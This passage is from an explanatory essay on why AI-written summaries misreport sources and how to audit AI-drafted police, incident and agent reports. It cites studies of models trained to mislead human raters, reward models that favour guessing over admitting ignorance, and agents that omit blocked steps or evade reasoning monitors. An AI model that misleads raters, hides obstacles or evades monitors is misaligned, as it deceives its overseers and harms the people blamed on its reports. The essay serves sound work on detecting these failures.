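4. When the source leaves a gap, a guess earns more than an admission that the source doesn't say.

Some evidence supports each step, but most of it comes from question answering. The results of the main early experiment on summaries partly conflict with it.

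### What raters notice

When Stiennon and colleagues studied summaries of Reddit posts, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguous wording, but it also meant that raters read the post already knowing the summary. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with clarity before accuracy.

The raters still caught many errors. They scored summaries higher for accuracy and coverage after preference training. They also marked down news summaries for unsupported claims. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person. Ten of those summaries contained information that wasn't in the article, and 13 left out a key point.

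In one test, the researchers took summaries written by people, reversed the participants' roles, and had reward models score both versions. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so a summarizer trained on its scores would usually get a lower score for crediting Chen's repair to Amara.

The same reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When a rater had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. That doesn't fit the idea that training always favors a short, simple story. In one example, which the researchers picked to show how accuracy and coverage can conflict, a woman planning her wedding worries that she will cry while trying on dresses. Four of seven raters chose the fuller summary, even though it said she had doubts about trying them on, which she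 never quite says. The other summary was accurate but left out her trouble with the bridal party.

These posts had at most 512 tokens, so a rater could read a whole post in a couple of minutes. By contrast, few people who judge a summary of a three-week log will read the log.

### Convincing without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters can't read everything. They had a version of Llama 2 7B answer two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. The researchers compared the model before and after preference training, using 250 questions and two reward models.

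| What the reward model learned from | Change in how often people approved the answer | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| people's judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| people's general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Training hardly made the model's answers more correct, but people approved more of them. With the first reward model, people were wrong more often than chance. The trained model's arguments had fewer contradictions but sometimes contained subtle errors about causes. It also invented more convincing evidence and picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

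When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of answers that people would approve, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward, not the training method itself, was responsible. However, the model's task was to argue for an answer, which encourages persuasion more than summarising does. The model is also small and dates from 2023.

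Training can increase errors that the reward doesn't measure. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models answering questions about a text made more unsupported claims in their reasoning when training rewarded only the final answer, even when that answer was correct. Rewarding faithful steps as well reduced these claims. Similarly, a summary that gets the outcome of an incident right could be rated highly even if its account of how the incident happened is wrong.

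Stiennon and colleagues also found that a summarizer can exploit a reward model's mistakes. As they trained summarizers harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually, people liked higher-scoring summaries less than lower-scoring ones. The penalty for drifting from the starting point helps limit this.

### When a guess pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model might guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

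They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a stated threshold *t*. A right answer still earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the chance that an answer is right is *p*, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a log gives no cause for a failure, a model is tested on the cause, and its best guess, the restart, has a 60% chance of being right.

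| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | guess |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The calculation is sound, but none of the ten tests was designed to measure whether a summary reports events faithfully, and people rate summaries on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. Rating on a scale can still reward guessing. Suppose that stating a cause makes a summary look more complete and raises its rating by one point, but a rater who notices that the source gives no cause takes off four. If *q* is the chance that the rater notices, the expected change is 1 − 4*q*, so inventing a cause raises the expected rating whenever *q* is less than a quarter.

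*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) provides some direct evidence that reward models often prefer an attempted answer to an admission of ignorance, even when the text doesn't contain enough information to support an answer. It tested open models and specialized reward models on pairs of answers or summaries based on a given text, and most did only slightly better than chance overall. Many also preferred shorter responses to more complete ones, the opposite of the bias that Stiennon and colleagues found. Whether training favors brevity evidently depends on the reward model.

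Finished models behave much as the argument predicts. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Some questions left out what they were about, like a log entry that reads "she restarted it" without a name. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and only 27 of them stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information. This doesn't show that preference training caused the behavior, since the study compared right and wrong answers, not stages of training. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which preference training reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions.

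### The same model before and after preference training

The strongest test compares summaries of the same documents by the same model at different stages of training. An early before-and-after comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), included two sets of texts to summarize but scored the summaries by how closely their wording matched a reference summary. Replacing "Chen" with "Amara" changes only one word, so the error would barely lower the score.

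In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents to measure faithfulness directly. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim that fits what models have learned and the other made a claim that conflicts with it. Each document presented its claim as the finding of a large study. A faithful summary would report the claim as written, with or without a separate note of disagreement. The researchers subtracted the share of faithful summaries for the conflicting documents from the share for the agreeing ones.

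| Model | Gap after training on example answers | Gap after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |

The type of error changed too. On safety-related topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that silently reversed a conflicting claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A reader of those summaries would believe the source had reported the opposite of what it did. A final stage of training, which rewarded answers that software could verify, did little to close the gap.

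In a separate run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated only the preference training, using pairs of outputs rebuilt so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were the preferred ones. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, so the content of the pairs matters, but about half of the gap remained.

Tulu 3's reward model usually preferred the faithful summary, choosing it in 78.6% of pairs on safety-related topics and 97.4% on topics where people disagree, such as political questions. On safety-related topics, this preference may have been too weak to outweigh other things that the training rewarded. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs penalized repeating a harmful claim more than failing to summarize it. But removing the safety data from an 8-billion-parameter model's training narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so other data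 must also have contributed.

A server log differs from most of these documents because it contains no dangerous medical advice and a model has no stored beliefs about Amara or Ben. The gap was close to zero on topics where people disagree and models apparently had no firm belief. A log could still conflict with a general expectation, for instance that restarts cause failures. When the researchers asked 19 versions of open models for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the average gap was 30.6 points on safety-related topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on the disputed topics. The gap for an ordinary incident report is probably between the last two figures.

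The gap also includes failures that a reader would notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of any model when asked simply to summarize, at 32.3 points. But on safety-related topics, it refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. On 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, all seven models tested almost never silently reversed the claim. When they were unfaithful, they usually softened it.

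The study therefore gives good evidence that preference training can make models misreport sources they have been trained to disagree with. It doesn't test whether the same training makes them merge two actors or leave out the event that explains the others. But the comparison of training stages for OLMo 2 found slightly fewer errors on simple links between words after preference training.

### Training that rewards faithfulness

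If weak rewards cause unfaithful summaries, better rewards should reduce them, and several studies report that they do. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a method that automatically builds pairs of outputs suited to a particular model and uses them for preference training. The resulting models summarized texts and described data more faithfully, according to automatic measures, GPT-4 and human judges, so preference training doesn't have to reduce faithfulness.

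Training can also penalize the wrong words in a summary instead of scoring the whole summary. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) marked the unfaithful passages in summaries and trained models not to produce them. All three methods it tested made summaries more faithful, but it didn't compare them with preference training, so it's unclear which would help more.

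Training a model to imitate human-written summaries can increase unsupported claims, even without preference training. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on summaries written by clinicians. The model's summaries became more fluent, but they contained 57 unsupported claims, nearly twice as many as before. A method guided by an automatic detector of such claims produced only 22. The increase may have occurred because clinicians know things about their patients that the notes don't contain, so a model trained to imitate their summaries may learn to add such details without a source.

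That result complicates the argument about raters, because fluent but unfaithful summaries can also come from the examples a model learned to imitate before anyone compared two of its outputs.

### What a short summary has to leave out

Any short summary loses detail, however the model was trained. This explains many omissions, and it fits the finding that models reported more of the deaths in a story when asked for them, since the request specified what to keep. The need for brevity doesn't explain a wrong name, because "Amara later restored service" is no shorter than "Chen later restored service".

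Lack of space doesn't explain the missing cause in the server summary either. The faulty version has 12 words, and so does this one:

> Reviewers traced the server failure to Amara's firewall change. Chen undid it.

It leaves out the times, the restart and the return of service, but it gives the cause, says who established it, and correctly describes what each person did. A simplification like this is harmless if the reader doesn't need the missing details and what remains doesn't suggest anything false. A distortion misleads the reader about who did what, when or why.

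| Summary | What it leaves out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The payment server was down for 25 minutes on Tuesday." | people and cause | harmless for a customer, but not for a manager who wants to prevent another failure |
| "Reviewers traced the server failure to Amara's firewall change. Chen undid it." | times, Ben's restart, return of service | harmless for most readers |
| "After Ben restarted the payment server, it failed. Chen later restored service." | firewall rule and review | distortion: Ben looks responsible |
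| "Firewall changes bring down the payment server." | everything specific to this incident | distortion: one failure becomes a general rule |

The last kind of distortion is common in summaries of research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who or what the finding covered, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 abstracts had one.

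| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

All four models had to shorten the same abstracts, but their results ranged from 31 to 89, so the need to be brief can't be the whole explanation. A user's wish for simplicity can't be either, because neither request asked for a simple account. The instruction to avoid inaccuracies made three of the four models worse. In the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, an instruction to be faithful helped most models but also made five of 15 less faithful.

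Summaries by human experts also weaken the case for brevity as the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three of the models with experts who had summarized the same 100 medical articles for a journal's readers. The odds of a broad conclusion were about 4.9 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The odds in the experts' summaries were about 1.3 times those in the original articles, a difference that could be due to chance. But the true ratio could be as high as about 2.4, so the experts may also have had a moderate tendency to overgeneralize. They were also writing for other experts, who would notice a careless claim.

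Some of these broad conclusions are harmless. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening, but many readers would draw the same conclusion from either. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may reward confident, widely applicable answers, but they tested finished models and didn't vary the training, so their study can't show what caused the differences between models.

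### Familiar stories without preference training

Next-word prediction could also favour a typical story. If restarts often come before failures in the text a model learned from, the model is likely to blame the restart even before it is trained on human ratings. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model trained only to match its training text will make some errors, even if the text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect an error rate at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. This result matters less for a summary, because the source supplies the facts, unless the source leaves a gap that the model can fill with what it learned in training.

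Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, showed how a false story can enter a model's accounts of events even when training does not favour it. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained versions of one Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected posts or on neutral text. They then asked each version for summaries, briefings and opinions about the fires.

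In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts wrote that police had arrested people for arson. Models trained on the corrected posts did so in three answers, and those trained on the neutral text did so in one. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. The others changed it, and one gave the number as 13. The wording of the posts mattered more than the number. In a second test, models that read about "arrests for arson" repeated the claim in more than half of their answers, even when the posts gave the correct count of 24. Models that read about charges over alleged deliberate fires never made the claim.

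This experiment shows that ordinary training on text can teach a model a simple account of who was to blame, which then appears in its briefings about the event. Someone who checked those briefings only for the false number would miss more than half of the false accounts. The experiment covers only one set of claims, and its prompts didn't include a source to summarize, so it doesn't show that a learned story would override a source in the prompt.

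Preference training could still strengthen a habit that began this way. To measure its effect separately, researchers could have a model summarise unfamiliar incident reports before and after preference training, at the same length each time, and count the swapped actors and missing causes. They could then repeat the training with pairs in which the preferred summary is the more faithful one, even if it reads less smoothly. None of these studies ran these tests on accounts of several people's actions.

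### When a model reports its own actions

AI agents also summarize their own work, and their reward may depend on what they admit. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared responses that gave the same answer but differed in whether they acknowledged a hint that had influenced it. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, preferred the response that didn't mention the hint in 63% to 71% of comparisons for the reasoning models tested. The test concerned honesty about a model's own reasoning, not faithfulness to a source, and the reward models developers actually used may behave differently.

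## Deciding how far to rely on an AI-written report

Someone who has to act on a summary can decide how much of it to check first, even though they can't change how the model was trained and often can't find out why it made a particular error. Checking matters most when they will use the report to hold someone to account, because a wrong name or cause then harms a particular person. Police reports, workplace incident reviews and accounts of what AI agents did are all used this way.

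### Police reports from body-camera audio

Some products draft police reports from facts that an officer types in, and others from the officer's answers to interview questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that the most ambitious products transcribe the audio from body-camera recordings and write a narrative from the transcript, without the officer's direct involvement.

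Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a tool of this last kind called Draft One. The officer edits and approves the draft. Fradella and White (2026) report in *AI is writing police reports* that hundreds of US police departments use Draft One. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. Fradella and White also note that nearly all criminal convictions in the US come from guilty pleas. The police report is therefore often the main account used to resolve a case, and a court may never test it.

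The most serious documented error came to light in Australia in October 2026, when police were testing Draft One on a past case. Its draft described a person with a hidden firearm who had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". In a live case, the draft would have accused a person of a crime that the only witness said had not happened.

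In a better-known error, an AI-drafted police report from Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had treated the soundtrack of a Disney film playing in the background as part of the incident, according to the OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026). This is an extreme case of naming the wrong actor, since the software attributed an event in the film to the officer.

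SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that the frog is the safest kind of error, because nobody would approve it. A more dangerous draft might state that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it, which would change an ambiguous movement into a man going for a gun.

If a tool works only from audio and nobody on the recording described where a hand went, the source supports neither version of the movement, and the officer has to supply the detail or remove it. The same is true of any silent act, such as a nod, a shove or a dropped bag. An officer who finds a sentence about such an act plausible may not notice that nothing in the audio supports it.

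Errors can also enter before drafting starts. The ACLU (2024) warns that mistakes in transcribing unclear audio may compound the language model's own mistakes. If the transcript has "I hit him" where the speaker said "I hid him", a faithful summary of the transcript will still misreport what was said. A reviewer therefore has to check the report against the recording rather than the transcript.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. There is somewhat better evidence on whether the tools save time, which is relevant to how carefully officers are likely to review the reports. Fradella and White cite a 2024 study of 85 officers and 755 reports to argue that the tools don't save time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, as Techdirt reported in *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Axon's chief executive has suggested that the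 software could free up 25% of an officer's time, according to Techdirt's *police reports* archive. A department that buys the tool to save time has a motive to keep the review short.

### What disclosure rules add

Utah and California were early to regulate AI-assisted police reports. Utah's Senate Bill 180, from 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report written with generative AI, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also requires a disclosure and the officer's signature. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage the software used.

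Prosecutors have also responded to police use of AI. In November 2026, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use such tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

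A disclaimer tells the reader that software wrote some of the report, but not which part. A defense lawyer who wants to know whether "into his waistband" came from the officer or the software needs the first draft, so California's rule on keeping drafts is more useful than the disclaimer. The draft also shows how much the officer changed. If officers approve most drafts with almost no changes, the drafts may be very good or the officers may be barely checking them, and someone has to compare a sample with the recordings to find out which.

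Both laws rely on the officer to find the errors, so the officer's signature is only as reliable as their check of the draft. The officer can usually compare the draft with the recording and with their own memory, which is quicker to consult.

### Why an eyewitness is a weak checker

An experiment published in September 2026 suggests that a faulty summary can alter people's memory of an event, which they would need to correct the summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first measured how well models summarize a filmed event, then tested how a misleading summary affects people who had seen the event.

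The films were two animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. The researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for a total of 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the instructions required at least 300 words of factual, neutral text with no speculation or invented facts.

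Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The summaries omitted an average of 51.6% of the central details, and each had between seven and 21 mistakes. Sixty percent added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road.

A 25-second clip can easily be described in 300 words, so lack of space can't explain the missing collision. The minimum length may have encouraged padding. But the models were working from video and may not have detected the impact at all, which is a different problem from leaving it out of a summary. The study tested only two models on two clips with one prompt, so it doesn't give an error rate for AI summaries in general, let alone for a tool that works from audio.

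In the second part, people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip, such as whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

| Summary that people read | Correct about the sign |
|---|---|
| named the right sign | 83.6% |
| named the wrong sign | 44.8% |

The researchers made the misleading summaries by taking AI-written summaries, removing the sentences about details that differed between the clips, and inserting AI-written text about the other clip. The experiment therefore shows the effect of one plausible false detail, not of the errors the models made by themselves. Nobody tested whether a summary that omits a collision makes people forget it.

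This result is easy to overstate. Guessing on a question with two answers gives 50%, and if about half of the 328 people in the analysis read a misleading summary, the difference between 44.8% and 50% could be due to chance. Most of these readers may have adopted the false sign, but the figures would also fit if many were left unsure. The accurate summaries may also have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten, which would explain part of the gap of nearly 39 points.

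Even so, either interpretation is a problem for review by an eyewitness. Such a review relies on the officer remembering the event independently and noticing where the draft differs. If reading the draft changes that memory, or merely makes the officer doubt it, the officer is less likely to notice the draft's errors and may sign it in good faith. A lawyer who later asks about a mistaken detail will then get the same mistake from the report and the witness, and may take this for confirmation.

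Knowing that an AI wrote a summary does not seem to protect readers from its errors. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), people who were told that an AI had written the summary formed false memories at about the same rate as those who were told a person had. Their trust in AI made no difference either. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar problem with judgment when AI summaries were shown alongside user reviews. Participants ranked the summaries below the reviews, but the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants recognized. Warning people to be skeptical may therefore do little if they already think they are.

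When an officer reads a faulty report may also matter. In 1978 experiments that the new study builds on, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information had a larger effect just before a memory test than right after the event. By that pattern, an officer who rereads the report on the morning of a trial would be more likely to be misled than one who read it only right after the event. Tools that interview the officer carry a related risk, since suggestive questioning by an AI system can also distort a witness's memory, according to the MIT Media Lab.

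Errors in an AI-written report can be hard to notice even for someone who was at the event. A police sergeant in Oklahoma City, an early user of Draft One, told Fortune (2024) that its draft about a search was completely accurate. The draft even included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. The software may well have usefully picked up a detail he missed, but since he could not confirm it from memory, only the recording could show whether the draft was right.

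Watching the recording appears to help. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false report impaired their memory and changed how they viewed the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage largely reduced these effects. The participants had only read about the incident, so the memory of an officer who was there might be more resistant to false information. The study is still the best available evidence that checking a report against the footage works.

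### Reports on what AI agents did

When an AI agent reports on a week of its own work, often no human watched the work happen. The supervisor has the agent's account, the transcript of everything it did, and perhaps another model's summary of that transcript.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests in November 2026, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

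Suppose Chen asks an agent to check the firewall rules on 12 servers after the outage, and the agent can't open the rule files on two of them. It reports, "I checked the firewall rules and found no further problems." This is true of ten servers, but Chen will assume that all 12 are safe because the report doesn't mention the two that the agent couldn't check. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". Chen doesn't need to know whether the model meant to mislead, because the two unchecked servers pose the same risk either way.

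This kind of omission is easier to catch than most, because a blocked step often leaves a trace. Ordinary software can list every command that failed and every file that didn't open, and a person can check whether the report accounts for each one. Chen could also ask for a table showing whether each server was checked and, if not, why, since a blank row is easier to spot than a missing sentence. The list of failures won't catch everything, because an empty file opens without an error but can still make a check worthless.

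Companies that develop AI also monitor transcripts. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring the full record of what its internal models do, including their written reasoning. A transcript may be too long for anyone to read, so a model's summary can be the only practical way to learn what it contains. But someone who reads only the summary doesn't see the evidence directly, and models that look for the decisive mistake in a long log often name the wrong step or leave much of the log unread.

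An agent's written reasoning is also weaker evidence than its actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If the agent wrote that it had checked a file, the reviewer should look for the command that opened the file and its output.

A company could test its transcript summaries on transcripts whose events are already known. For example, it could run agents on tasks with some files deliberately removed, have a model summarize each run, and count how many of the missing files appear in the summaries. The score would be a better guide to how far to trust an agent report than a general benchmark score for summarizing news or novels.

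### Which claims to check first, and who should check them

Checking everything may cost more than writing the report by hand. The Oklahoma City search lasted nearly an hour, and the sergeant normally spent 30 to 45 minutes on such a report, so watching the whole recording would take longer than writing. A reviewer therefore needs an order of priority:

1. **Blame.** Trace every claim that somebody could hold against a person or a system, and confirm who did the act or spoke the words.
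2. **Sequence.** Confirm the order of the main events, above all of anything that came shortly before the harm.
3. **Cause.** Find the passage that gives the cause and who established it.
4. **Missing events.** Go through the source for denials, failed steps and other people's acts that the report leaves out.
5. **Everything else.** Check a random sample.

The first three take priority because errors there do the most damage and automated checkers are weakest on order and cause. For a recording, the reviewer should also listen to some of what comes before and after the matching words. In the Australian case, the woman's statement contains the word "threats", so a reviewer who searched a transcript for that word and stopped there could have passed the claim.

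The fourth step starts from the source instead of the report, and it protects the person under suspicion. In the server incident, a manager who is about to reprimand Ben should search the source for any other change to the system before 09:40, and would find Amara's firewall rule.

Before opening the draft, the officer checking it should write down who was there, who did what and in what order. These notes record what the officer remembered before the draft could affect that memory. The officer can then mark where the draft differs from the notes and use the footage to settle each difference.

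For serious cases, a second person who was not at the scene should check the claims about blame against the recording. This person has no memory of the event and so has to rely on the evidence. Small departments will find this difficult, and about three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These agencies could reserve the second check for reports that may lead to a charge.

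In a workplace review, Amara, Ben and Chen should each see the claims about themselves before anyone acts on them. They know where the evidence is, but their word shouldn't settle the matter because they have an interest in the outcome. Whoever checks an agent's report should work from the raw transcript and not rely on the agent to check itself. A different model can help find passages, but a person should read the ones that assign blame.

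A department or company can also test its reviewers by planting a few errors in drafts from closed cases and counting how many the reviewers find. Most of the errors should be plausible, such as a statement moved from one speaker to another, because spotting an absurd error is not much of a test.

### How many claims to check

Even a low error rate adds up over a long report. Suppose that 2% of a tool's claims are wrong and that errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes no other more likely. The chance that a 40-claim report has at least one error is:

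1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

So 55% of such reports would contain an error. If the tool got 1% of claims wrong, 33% of reports would contain one. To bring that down to 5%, the tool could get only about one claim in 780 wrong.

Errors often occur together. If a model confuses Amara with Chen, every claim about either of them may be wrong. Suppose the 40 claims form ten groups of four, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. With the same 2% error rate, only 18% of reports would contain an error, but each of those would contain at least four. The 55% estimate therefore assumes that errors occur independently.

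A department can't know its tool's error rate without measuring it. It can draw claims at random from many reports, check each against the source and count the errors. Suppose it checks 300 claims and finds none wrong. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A rate of 1% would produce it slightly less than 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The department can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of claims checked. The last column of the table shows how many reports could still contain an error if the true rate were at the limit.

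| Claims checked, no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | 40-claim reports with an error at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 70% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11% |

One perfect report of 40 claims is very weak evidence that the next one will be perfect. Even 300 claims without an error are compatible with a tool that makes a mistake in a third of such reports. If the department finds one error among the 300, the highest error rate compatible with the results rises from about 1% of claims to about 1.6%.

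The sample has to include enough of the claims that matter. If only 30 of the 300 claims assign blame, finding no errors among those 30 shows only that the error rate for blame is below about 9.5%. In a serious case, a reviewer should therefore trace every claim that assigns blame and sample the rest. Drawing one claim from each of 300 reports is better than drawing 40 from each of seven or eight, because errors cluster within reports and each further claim from the same report adds less information.

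The calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only 80% of them, the limit for 300 claims rises from about 1% to about 1.25%. Paid readers who checked short stories sentence by sentence caught 58% of the errors, and at that rate the limit would be about 1.7%.

To measure omissions, the department also has to sample from the source, because claims sampled from a report can't show what the report left out. It can pick important events at random from recordings or logs and count how many are missing from the matching reports. The same formula applies, so finding none missing among 300 events would put the omission rate below about 1%. The department has to draw new samples for each new version of the tool, because these limits apply only to the version that wrote the reports.
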